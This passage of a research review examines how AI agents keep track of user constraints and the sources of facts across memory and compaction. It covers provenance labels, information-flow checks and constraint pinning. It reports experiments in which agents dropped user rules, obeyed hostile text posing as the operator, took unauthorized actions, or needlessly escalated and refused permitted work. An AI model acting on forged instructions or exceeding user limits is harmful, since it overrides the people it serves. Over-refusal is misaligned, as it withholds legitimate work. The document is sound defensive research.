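Gemini saved the most and did the worst with its own memory, largely because it declined to answer 42% of the questions. All the questions had answers, so the benchmark counted each refusal as an error, though a refusal would harm the contract user less than a wrong cap.

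Qwen 3.8 27B answered more than 90% of the shorter LongMemEval questions correctly but only 54% of these. On LongMemEval, Yadav's software chose excerpts from the original text, while here the model had to rely on its own notes. A LongMemEval score obtained from excerpts is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent that writes its own memory will perform.

DyadMem shows whether a rule survives from one conversation to the next. It has no outside documents containing a different rule, so it cannot show whether an agent would accept one from a vendor.

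### Whether a memory affects what the agent does

These benchmarks all score answers to questions, but the contract user cares about what the agent signs. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs using three memory systems. The share of bugs fixed stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share fixed without memory.

To find out why, the researchers had a model follow each memory through the rest of the recording and judge whether it was relevant and whether it influenced the agent. Most of the memories were irrelevant. Of the relevant ones, between 51% and 80% had no influence, depending on the system. Whether an attempt succeeded did not always reflect the effect of memory. Of the attempts in which a memory helped, 23% still failed. Harmful memories influenced only 16 attempts, five of which succeeded.

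The memories in this study held lessons about code, not user instructions, so the rates may not apply to a spending limit. But an agent could retrieve the user's $48,000 cap and then accept $52,000, and a benchmark that checked only retrieval would count this as a success.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score on LongMemEval, LoCoMo, BEAM or MemoryAgentBench shows that a system can find, combine and update facts from a long history, but not that it keeps their sources apart, because these benchmarks rarely include conflicts between what the user said and what another source says. A low score is more informative, since an agent that cannot find a limit the user set cannot apply it.

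*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) uses sources that conflict. It gives each of 480 invented people five records of the same month: a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and device data. Each kind of record is wrong in its own way. For example, planners overstate what people meant to do, and self-reports overstate exercise and understate working hours.

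The best language model answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for a statistical method that learned from examples how each source errs. Always trusting the best single source for a question gave 77%, while a majority vote among the sources gave about 69%, because several biased records could outvote an accurate one. Describing the biases to the language models in words added only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

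This test comes closest to the contract task, but the models received the five records as separate documents, so they never had to remember which source a claim came from. The questions also concern what happened, not who is entitled to decide.

### A test that changes only the source

Some smaller tests change only a claim's source. AuthMem-Bench changes who makes a claim before a model saves it to memory, and LaunderBench changes which pages a claim depends on. Both use short texts, while the interference studies use long streams but never change who supplied a value.

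A fuller test would run the whole contract task, with 200 documents arriving through real tools and the agent's usual compaction and memory software. The user would set a cap, and one email from the vendor would mention "your budget" with a different figure. The test would need four versions, with all the other documents identical.

| Version | User's cap | Figure in the vendor's email | Which comes first |
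|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48,000 | $52,000 | User's message |
| 2 | $52,000 | $48,000 | User's message |
| 3 | $48,000 | $52,000 | Vendor's email |
| 4 | $52,000 | $48,000 | Vendor's email |

An agent that always uses the earliest figure is right in versions 1 and 2, one that always uses the latest is right in versions 3 and 4, and one that always uses the lower is right in versions 1 and 3. Each scores 50%. An agent that guesses gets all four right only one time in 16. Giving credit only for passing all four versions would distinguish agents that attend to the source from those that rely on these shortcuts.

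An agent that always obeyed the user would still pass, so the test also needs four versions about the expiry date, for which the signed contract is better evidence than the user's word. Researchers would record the price the agent accepts, the expiry date it uses, and its answer when asked who gave each figure. They would also keep every summary and memory entry to find the step at which a figure was attributed to the wrong source.

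Such a test would take a lot of computation. An agent that goes wrong 5% of the time would typically fail in one to nine runs out of 100, so smaller samples would give little information about rare mistakes. Running each of the eight versions 100 times would require 800 long tasks, and the agents would read 160,000 documents in total.

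## Does labelling each fact with its source help?

A provenance label records where a piece of information came from. In the contract agent's notes, "Budget: $48,000" would carry the label "user", and "$52,000" would carry "vendor's email". Developers can put these labels in three places, which differ in who writes the label and what happens if the model ignores it.

| Place | Who writes the label | What enforces it |
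|---|---|---|
| The text the model reads | Whoever wrote that text, including outsiders | Nothing, if the model ignores it |
| The structure of the memory store | A model or program, when it saves the entry | Software that rejects or hides entries without a source |
| A check before an action | Software, when the information arrives | Software that blocks the action |

### Labels in the text

In the audit by Liao and colleagues, marking a rival claim as untrusted removed only about half of the errors it caused. Kwon tested a different label, a warning that a remembered figure might be unreliable. The expense and access agents again worked from a remembered budget or clearance that was too high, and they could escalate, which means passing the decision to a person. The memory took one of three forms:

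- the bare figure;
- the figure with a note that it was an old record nobody had reconciled;
- the figure with a statement that it was known to be unreliable and an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it.

With the bare figure, all five models wrongly approved about two-thirds of the expenses and 77% of the access requests. The table gives the results with the note. The last column comes from another run in which the remembered clearance was correct, so the agent did not need to escalate.

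| Model | Expenses wrongly approved | Access wrongly granted | Correct memory, needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 77% | 0% |

The note helped the two Claude models but barely helped GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It also made most of the models hesitate over good information.

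The instruction to distrust the figure prevented nearly all the wrong decisions because the agents escalated requests instead of deciding them. With the instruction, all five models escalated every request even when the remembered clearance was correct. A contract agent given the same instruction would keep asking the user to confirm the real $48,000 cap.

The position of the warning may matter. In another experiment, Kwon wrote the doubt into the claim itself, describing Alice's clearance as recorded but never verified, and wrongful grants fell to almost zero in all five models. Kwon's explanation is that a warning next to a confident statement leaves the statement intact. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

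Kwon also read the reasons three models gave for granting requests when the memory read "Alice is reportedly an admin". GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt in 19 grants each, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19. A more prominent label might help the first two models, but Sonnet was already mentioning the doubt. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 granted no requests when the claim carried a word such as "probably", and it was the only model to resist most hearsay.

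Anyone who can write to the memory can also write the source label. Kwon attributed the false clearance to four invented authorities, including a security audit and a check by the IT department, and all five models granted 83% of requests in each case.

A second source worked better than any of these labels. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory with Alice's true clearance, and they decided every request correctly without escalating any, whether the directory contradicted the memory or agreed with it. Even the unlabelled false figure did no harm once the agent could check the directory, although Kwon had made sure the directory was always right. In the contract task, the agent could compare its note of the cap with the user's original message if the software had kept it.

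### A store that ties claims to evidence

A memory store can enforce a rule about sources without relying on the model that reads the entries. Jin and colleagues based their memory system, MemIR, on the psychological concept of source monitoring. It distinguishes evidence, cues and claims. Evidence is text copied word for word from the conversation. Cues, such as names, dates and topics, help the software search. Claims are short statements of fact, and only claims may serve as facts in an answer.

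MemIR works in five steps:

1. Software groups the conversation into pages and splits each page into passages.
2. A model extracts cues from the passages.
3. A model writes the claims for each page. Every cue and claim must link to at least one passage.
4. When a question arrives, software searches all the items by keyword and by meaning, then replaces each result with the claims linked to it. It discards any result that has no linked claim.
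5. Software ranks the claims, a model selects the most useful ones, and the answering model receives them with their passages and dates. If they are insufficient, the model's instructions tell it to say so.

The rule in the third step is:

sup(x) ≠ ∅ and sup(x) ⊆ S

Here x is any cue or claim, sup(x) is the set of passages linked to it, and S is the set of all stored passages. A claim the model made up, with no passage linked to it, cannot enter the store.

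In one example, a user planned something for 3 PM and later moved it to 4 PM. The search found both the old time and the new one. The model chose the claim about 4 PM as the direct answer and kept the 3 PM passage as history, so the answering model could identify 4 PM as the replacement.

Jin and colleagues compared MemIR with 12 other systems on LoCoMo and five on the 100,000-token version of BEAM. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the memories and answered the questions, and another model judged the answers.

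| Test | MemIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: one fact | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo: several facts combined | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| LoCoMo: time | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo: facts plus general knowledge | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM: contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| BEAM: questions with no answer | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| BEAM: average of ten types | 48.3 | 40.7 |

The largest gains came on contradictions and unanswerable questions, where careless use of sources should do the most harm, but scores there are still low. The reader model also matters a great deal. MemIR's average on BEAM fell to about 30 when Qwen3-14B replaced GPT-4.1 mini.

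The researchers tested which parts of the design mattered by removing the claims, the cues, the rule in the fourth step, or the grouping of each claim with its evidence. They conclude that all four contribute. Without claims, the answering model had to work out the facts from loose passages, and a passage on the right topic could pass for evidence. Without the rule in the fourth step, search results could reach the answer with no claim behind them.

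These tests measured answers about conversations, so they cannot show whether MemIR would keep a vendor's figure apart from a user's. MemIR's rule also requires only that a claim have a link, and the linked passage may not support the claim, as Liu and Zhao often found. For example, MemIR would accept "The user's limit is $52,000" if the model linked it to the vendor's email.

Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, presents a system that adds a check on the link. It saves the user's message before any model interprets it and never alters that copy, although the user can delete it. A program then picks out exact values, such as dates, amounts and web addresses. Next, a model proposes facts, and four rules test each one against the saved message:

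- the wording must overlap enough with the original;
- exact values must match;
- the person or thing the fact is about must appear in the original or among known names;
- the fact must preserve any negation or uncertainty.

In an audit of 132 proposed facts, the rules rejected 11, mostly because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a value. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to check. The exact-value rule would stop an agent from saving the user's cap as $45,000 after a copying error. But if the user pasted in the vendor's email, which contains the phrase "your budget of $52,000", the agent could save that figure as the user's budget without breaking any of the four rules.

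Keeping the original has another advantage. If the extracted fact is wrong or missing, someone can find the mistake and repair it.

Eywa scored 90% on LoCoMo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both writing the memories and answering the questions. This score isn't comparable with MemIR's because the models and the judge were different. It also measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the saved evidence contributed. On LongMemEval, Eywa missed 59 of 500 questions. In 51 of them, a source label could not have helped because the needed fact was never extracted, never found by the search, or lost before it reached the answering model.

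### Deleting summary entries that have no source

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) applies a source check to compaction. Min and Chen collected 29 summarizing prompts from agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to give decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries mix what happened with the summarizing model's suggestions for what should happen next, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

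Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt for tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They found that 18% of the entries had no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. The figure was 68% for open to-do items and 86% for the user's pending requests. They then traced 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no source.

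In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the friend the list of movies. The agent sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend hadn't asked for.

Their method, Source-Judged Compaction, leaves the agent and the summarizing model unchanged. Software splits each new summary into entries and gathers relevant-looking passages from the apps' outputs. Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, then estimates how likely each entry is to contain information from those passages or the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and keeps the others word for word. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts.

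| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summaries | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The average success rate also rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the fourth. The checks cost less than $0.002 per task. They worked less well when the summarizing model judged its own entries, and the agent was then less reliable than with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings. When Min and Chen repeated the same requests, the summarizing model changed its verdict on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

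This method would be risky for the contract agent because it doesn't count the user's prompt as a source. In the tests, each task was a single instruction that stayed in the context, so deleting a restatement of it lost little. But if the contract user raised the cap to $50,000 on the second day, a summary entry with the new cap would have no source in any tool output, and the software would probably delete it. The vendor's $52,000 would survive because it came from an email. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would need to count as a source in longer conversations, but they haven't tested that.

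Deleting an entry could do harm even in the single-instruction tests. One deleted entry contained a reminder to text only newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this limit from the original instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of three attempts.

### Labels and permission to act

A label can also show which actions a saved fact may justify. Zhan and colleagues used three in AuthMem-Bench:

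- "Authorized" for something the user said or endorsed;
- "Attested" for something the assistant said;
- "Unendorsed" for something that came from a tool.

An unendorsed claim may stay in memory as background, but the agent needs the user's approval before using it in a protected action, such as changing the customer's address.

The simplest way to label a fact is to name its source in the entry's wording. When models were asked to record each claim's source, the share of cases in which they wrongly gave a claim authority fell from over half to about a tenth. Wording such as "a third-party report says" did less to restrain the agents that later read the entries.

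Zhan and colleagues gave seven models the same saved claims in several forms. The table shows how often the agents acted when the user had not authorized the action, and how often they carried it out correctly when the user had authorized it.

| What the agent read | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entry | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Entry worded to include its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
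| Plain entry with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Plain entry, always labelled "Unendorsed" | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Plain entry with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the wording and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A useful label reduces unauthorized actions without reducing authorized ones. The general warning reduced both equally, much as Kwon's instruction to distrust did. The correct label stopped most of the unauthorized actions and none of the authorized ones.

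Part of the benefit may come from the instructions that accompanied the labels, which explained what each label allowed. The prompts that gave the source in the wording had no such explanation. Even with the correct label, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33% of cases.

In a full run, the software has to produce the labels itself. Zhan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the memory entries, then had Qwen3.7-Max read the numbered conversation and choose the one message that most directly established each entry. Ordinary code turned that message's role into a label, so Qwen never decided what an entry could authorize. The labels matched a reference model's on 98.7% of 4,453 entries.

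With the predicted labels, Gemini's unauthorized actions fell from 59 to 0, and it completed 140 of the 350 authorized actions, up from 139. Its success rate stayed near 40% partly because it had saved only 256 of the 350 authorized claims.

The 350 cases came from only 50 conversations. If those conversations are the independent units, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% despite zero observed failures. The Gemini agent also received each label as text and complied with it. No program enforced the labels, so a less compliant agent such as GPT-5.4 mini could have ignored them.

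### Software that checks the action

A source tag in the context protects the user only if the model takes it into account. Information-flow tracking instead relies on a check outside the model. The software labels each piece of information when it arrives, and combined information keeps the labels of its parts. Before a tool runs, a program checks the labels against a fixed rule. Even if the model believes the user's limit is $52,000, the program can refuse to place the order because that figure is labelled as the vendor's.

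The simplest way to pass labels on is to give a result the label of its least trusted input:

trust(result) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

Suppose the user's words have a trust level of 2, the assistant's 1, and a vendor's email 0. A draft order that combines the user's cap with the vendor's price gets 0, and a program that requires 2 will block it until the user approves.

This rule fails when a language model does the combining, because anything in its context might have influenced what it wrote. After the contract agent has read one email, every sentence it writes would get a trust of 0, including an accurate note of the user's cap. AuthMem-Bench tested a version of this rule by giving every entry the least permissive label of any source in the conversation. The agents then refused nearly all the authorized actions as well, as shown in the table row where every entry is "Unendorsed".

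Researchers have proposed narrower rules. PIF, described by Zhan and colleagues, passes on labels only from inputs it estimates influenced the model's output. That estimate can be wrong, and Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that influence is not the same as support. Fides tracks both whether information is trustworthy and whether it is confidential. CXI, proposed in 2026, decides whether a call may run based on the authority behind its individual fields, its effect and the call itself.

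Rules for individual fields would suit the contract task. The price in an order normally comes from the vendor, so a program that accepted only prices supplied by the user would block almost every purchase. It should instead accept the vendor's price and check that it is no higher than the limit the user set. For the approval rule, it should check that the user has approved this particular contract.

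The survey lists CaMeL and Fides as defences that track how untrusted data spreads. According to the survey, much of the work on controlling agents while they run has not been peer-reviewed, and none of the benchmarks it lists tests the whole chain from source to action. AuthMem-Bench's result is therefore evidence for accurate labels, but it is little evidence of how well software enforces them.

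### Wrong labels and mixed sources

If a source label is wrong, software that enforces it will consistently act on the error. Zhan and colleagues assume that attackers can't change who is recorded as the author of a message, and their code treats everything under the user's role tag as authorized. It would therefore treat text pasted from the vendor's email as authorized, along with the prefilled prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. To prevent this, the software would have to record that the text came from a paste or a link before adding the role tag.

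Finding the right source afterwards is harder when many sources are similar. In *ProvenanceGuard*, Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks the sources in an agent's answers. It splits an answer into claims, finds the tool output that best matches each one, tests whether that output supports the claim, and compares that output with the source the answer names. In one example, an answer attributes a clinical trial's finding to a patient's chart. A checker that looked only for support somewhere in the evidence would accept the claim.

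The program identified the right source for 86% of 260 claims from a medical agent and caught all 50 cases where researchers had deliberately swapped the sources. However, about a third of the claims it blocked in that test were in fact supported. On a harder benchmark with many similar sources, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 23% of the time. The contract task resembles the harder benchmark, because dozens of its documents quote a price for the same renewal.

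Some facts have no single source. AuthMem-Bench includes claims that combine the user's words with a tool's output. When the models had to store every claim, the share of these that gained too much authority rose by 83 percentage points, more than for any other kind. The instruction to preserve sources reduced that increase by 75 points. But the labelling model still had to choose one message as the source of each entry. If it chose the user's message for "User wants a three-year term to reduce costs", the vendor's idea of a longer term would also be treated as authorized. The agent can avoid this by saving two entries, one for the user's wish to save money and one for the vendor's claim that a longer term costs less per year.

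A correct label doesn't make a claim true. Joshi states that Eywa can show that a user made a statement but not that the statement is right. Min and Chen found that 92.2% of summary entries with a source were correct, compared with 90.6% of those without one. Deleting the entries without a source therefore removed few factual errors, and the method's benefit probably came from removing plans that the summarizing model had added.

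The agent could correctly label the contract's two reported expiry dates, 30 June as "user" and 31 May as "signed contract". AuthMem-Bench's policy would treat the user's date as authorized and the contract's date as unendorsed, because the policy covers permission, not accuracy. An agent that took "Authorized" as a sign of truth would work to 30 June and miss the deadline.

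## Does keeping the user's facts permanently in view help?

A source label is useless once the fact it belongs to has dropped out of the context. Pinned memory prevents this by having the software around the model include a short text, word for word, in every context. In the contract task, that text would be the user's own sentences about the cap and the approval rule.

### How pinning works

1. When the user sends a message, a model or a set of rules picks out any statement that will matter later.
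2. The software copies the user's exact words, with the date, into a record outside the conversation.
3. After each compaction, it puts the record back into the context.
4. It compares the text in the context with the record and repairs any difference.
5. When the user changes a fact, it updates the record.

The context after a compaction then has four parts:

context = system prompt + pinned text + summary + recent messages

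The fourth step is easy because ordinary code can compare two exact copies. A summary is harder to check because it may restate the user's limit in different words, so a model has to judge whether the meaning is intact. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends having a model check whether the summary preserves each pinned limit, and using a fixed rule to block or repair any summary that has lost one.

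### From MemGPT to current agents

In 2023, Charles Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT, which divided a model's context into fixed instructions, a queue of recent messages, and a small block for key facts about the user. When the queue grew too long, the software moved old messages into searchable storage and left a summary in their place, but the block stayed in the context. The model edited the block by calling functions, so the block contained the model's wording, and a mistaken edit stayed in view too.

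Claude Code reloads its instruction file and OpenClaw keeps a copy of the user's current request, which protects some text in a similar way. But if the user types a cap into the chat and then makes another request, both methods may miss the cap.

OpenAI's Codex has instructed the summarizing model to include "constraints, or user preferences" along with progress and next steps, according to the prompt reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Wang and colleagues tested a summarizing prompt aimed specifically at the user's constraints. It helped, but the summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40% of them. A separate step that extracted the constraints and added them after the summary kept 90.3%. With the extracted constraints in the context, a model choosing between two answers picked the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time.

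### Constraint Pinning

Chen tested a method called Constraint Pinning on the office tasks in which a single compaction had raised rule-breaking from zero to 30%. With the rule pinned, the seven models never broke it in 189 episodes, or in another 189 that included hostile text meant to get the rule dropped. A larger run of 270 episodes on five models also had no violations, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

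The pinned rule took about 47 tokens. In a context of 100,000 tokens, its share is:

47 / 100,000 = 0.047%

An agent rereads its context at every step, so 47 tokens of pinned facts add 14,100 tokens of reading over 300 steps, to a total of up to 30 million. The proportional increase is larger for a summary. Wang and colleagues tested summaries of 300 to 860 tokens, which the pinned facts would make 5% to 16% longer.

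In Chen's tests, pinning a rule did not make agents less likely to complete permitted actions. Chen gave three models permitted versions of the same actions, such as buying something under the limit or emailing a colleague. The agents completed 99% of these with the rule pinned, compared with 90% with the full history and no pin. A contract agent with a pinned cap should therefore still accept a $47,000 offer that is under the cap.

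Chen also compared pinning with two other protections. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which agents broke the rule.

| Protection | After compaction | After compaction with hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 42 |
| Warning that retrieved text is untrusted | 43 | 45 |
| Rule in the system message | 0 | 0 |
| Pinned rule | 0 | 0 |

The warning didn't help because the rule was already gone. The system message worked as well as pinning, for those who can edit it.

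The stress tests used three models and five company policies, with 60 episodes per test.

| Test | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Compaction without a pin | 50% |
| Compaction with a pin | 0% |
| Pin among 15 unrelated rules | 0% |
| A tool output announces that the rule no longer applies, and the software then summarizes it | 2% |
| A recent message posing as the operator cancels the pinned rule | 17% |
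| The same message, but the pin states that conversation and tool content can't override it | 10% |

The stronger wording in the last test seems to help, but the difference, about ten violations against six, could easily be chance. Chen argues that no wording can solve the problem, because a genuine update and a forged one both reach the model as text. The real update has to come through a channel that outsiders can't write to. In the contract task, the software could let the user change the cap only through a form, so an email announcing a new limit of $52,000 would not change the pinned cap. The model could still act on the email, so the price check before an order would still be needed.

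Chen's tests have some gaps. Each session states its rule in a separate turn, which makes the rule easy to find, and the agent makes only one decision. Chen also searched for the most effective hostile wording, which raised violations to between 65% and 100%, depending on the model, when the rule was not pinned. The paper reports results for pinning only against simpler attacks, although pinning should also resist the stronger ones because they work by changing the summary. Chen reproduced the loss of rules in LangGraph and AutoGen, two widely used agent frameworks, but gives no results for pinning in either.

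### Weaker results from small models

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, independently developed a similar method, SafeContext, and found much smaller gains. SafeContext reserves part of the context for rules before other text can fill it. Some versions also repeat the rules near the final question when space runs short. The main tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and limited everything the model read to 260 tokens.

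The version with reminders raised the share of answers that respected every rule from about 3% to 6% compared with cutting off the oldest text, but it brought no overall gain over a strong structured summary. In a test with tool outputs and planning notes, a Qwen model broke the rules in 65% of cases with the structured summary and 64% with SafeContext added.

These results conflict with Chen's less than they seem to, because the models were weaker, the space was extremely tight, and an answer counted only if it respected every rule. Placement also mattered. In one test, Llama respected an average of 36% to 50% of the rules in the original order and 64% to 97% when the rules came last. A developer using a small model might therefore do better to put the pinned text near the end of the context.

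### Training a model to summarize better

A developer can also train the model that writes the summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for completing coding tasks and used that reward to train both their summaries and their actions. On 200 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.5-Air with compaction on fixed 59.8% before this training and 66.4% after it.

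It is unclear whether CompactionRL keeps the user's first request permanently in context. The software copies the request into the prompt for the summary, so the summarizing model sees it right before writing. According to the paper's formula, the rebuilt context then contains only the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns. But the prompt for a later quality check lists the original request as part of the rebuilt context, so the software may keep it.

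In that quality check, Claude Opus 5 scored how well the summaries preserved the task's requirements. They averaged 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for a model trained without compaction. However, the training rewards only correct solutions, so it encourages a model to keep requirements that affect the result but not rules that the tests don't check, such as the contract user's approval rule.

### Choosing what to pin

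Constraint Pinning needs a rule that the software can quote. Chen excludes limits that users only imply, for example by showing annoyance at a previous reseller. SafeContext's automatic detector did about as well as marking rules by hand, but the test rules were explicit, such as "Never delete data."

Even an exact quotation can lose its meaning without the question it answers. If the agent asks whether it may accept a two-year term and the user replies "Yes, that's fine", the software has to pin both the question and the reply, so the pinned text includes the agent's words as well as the user's.

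Shah and Kathrotia advise extracting limits only from trusted user messages, before any retrieved content enters the context, so that hostile text can't influence the list. If the contract user raises the cap on the second day, the context already contains many of the vendor's emails, so the extracting model should receive only the user's message and any question that message answers. Pasted text is still a risk. If the software pins "your budget of $52,000" from an email the user pasted, the wrong figure comes back after every compaction, whereas an unpinned mistake might eventually drop out. Asking the user to confirm each new pin would catch this, but it would also interrupt them more often.

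Pinning also preserves the user's mistakes. If the user gives an expiry date of 30 June but the date in the signed contract is 31 May, the pinned date would stay in view while the correct one could be lost in a summary. Pinning is safer for limits, permissions and preferences than for facts the agent can check.

### Outdated pins and full blocks

A word-for-word copy of what the user said can be out of date if the user has since changed their mind. If the user writes "you can go up to $50,000", the software must detect that this replaces the $48,000 cap, or it will pin both. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. In that study, removing contradicted entries kept accuracy steady.

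Pins also need a scope, because the cap applies to this renewal and not to next year's. Even two current pins can conflict. The user may have set a cap of $48,000 and insisted that the service must not lapse, while every available offer exceeds the cap. Chen's test used 15 unrelated rules, so it doesn't cover such conflicts. The agent can't use dates to decide which pin to follow, since neither statement replaces the other, so it has to ask the user.

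At 47 tokens each, 213 pins would take up about 10,000 tokens, or a tenth of a 100,000-token context. Long before the block reached that size, it could contain several budgets, dates and permissions from different tasks, and the model would again have to choose among similar items.

A revised version of *Ghost in the Context* tested what happens when the rules don't fit in the space reserved for them. In 25 of 48 constructed cases, simple pinning ran the model with some of the rules missing. Adding a size check before each run made the software stop in those 25 cases. Santos-Grueiro also designed a more elaborate system but found no measured advantage over repeating the exact rules that apply and checking that they fit. For the contract agent, stopping means asking the user which limits still matter.

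### Facts in view that the agent doesn't use

In the inbox experiment, agents sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in view. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents use the information in their memory. Its system rewrites memory entries for each request, so it isn't pinned memory, but the agent that answers has the entries in view. Each entry contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and its status (active, superseded or retracted).

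Lu and colleagues wrote short conversations on ten topics in which a user kept a preference, replaced it or withdrew it. Two agents, one running on a Qwen model and the other on a DeepSeek model, then answered a multiple-choice question about each conversation, seeing only the memory and the question. Both agents answered all ten questions correctly when the user had kept the preference and nine of ten when the user had replaced it. When the user had withdrawn it, all ten memories recorded the withdrawal, but Qwen got only one question right and DeepSeek two.

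The memories were short, so a long context can't explain these failures. They likely happen because a withdrawn preference, unlike a replaced one, leaves the agent with no new preference to follow, so the old one remains the only specific guidance. The contract agent may therefore handle a change from $48,000 to $50,000 but keep avoiding resellers after the user drops that preference.

Deleting the withdrawn preference from the block would keep the agent from following it there, but the old wording might survive in the agent's notes with nothing to show that it no longer applies. Lu and colleagues prefer to keep the record so that the agent can recognize the withdrawn preference when it reappears in other words.

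DeepSeek also had trouble with the scope of preferences. Some preferences applied only when the user was with a partner, and the memories always recorded this condition. When the question concerned the user alone, Qwen was right in all ten cases and DeepSeek in two.

Instruction files that agents always load have a similar weakness. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software, so those rules work only if the model follows them. The same is true of a pinned price cap unless a program checks the price.

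### Pinning and the four errors

| Error in the contract task | What pinning the user's words does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses the $48,000 cap | Restores the cap after every compaction | The agent may see the cap and ignore it |
| The agent uses $52,000 as the cap | Keeps the right figure available for comparison | An outdated or mistaken pin strengthens the wrong figure |
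| The agent attributes the rival's $45,000 to the user | Shows some of what the user did say | The $45,000 still needs a label naming the rival |
| The agent records that the user chose a three-year term | Gives software something to check the entry against | A missing pin doesn't prove that the user never agreed |

Pinning helps most with the first two errors, which involve facts the user supplied. The other two involve claims from elsewhere. Software can pin the user's statements because there are few of them, but there are too many retrieved claims to pin, so it has to label them instead.

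The false record shows how the two methods can work together. Before saving "User has decided on a three-year term", the software could look for a pinned statement in which the user made that decision. If it found none and the vendor's email still had its label, it could save the entry as the vendor's suggestion. If the label was missing too, the software would have to ask the user.
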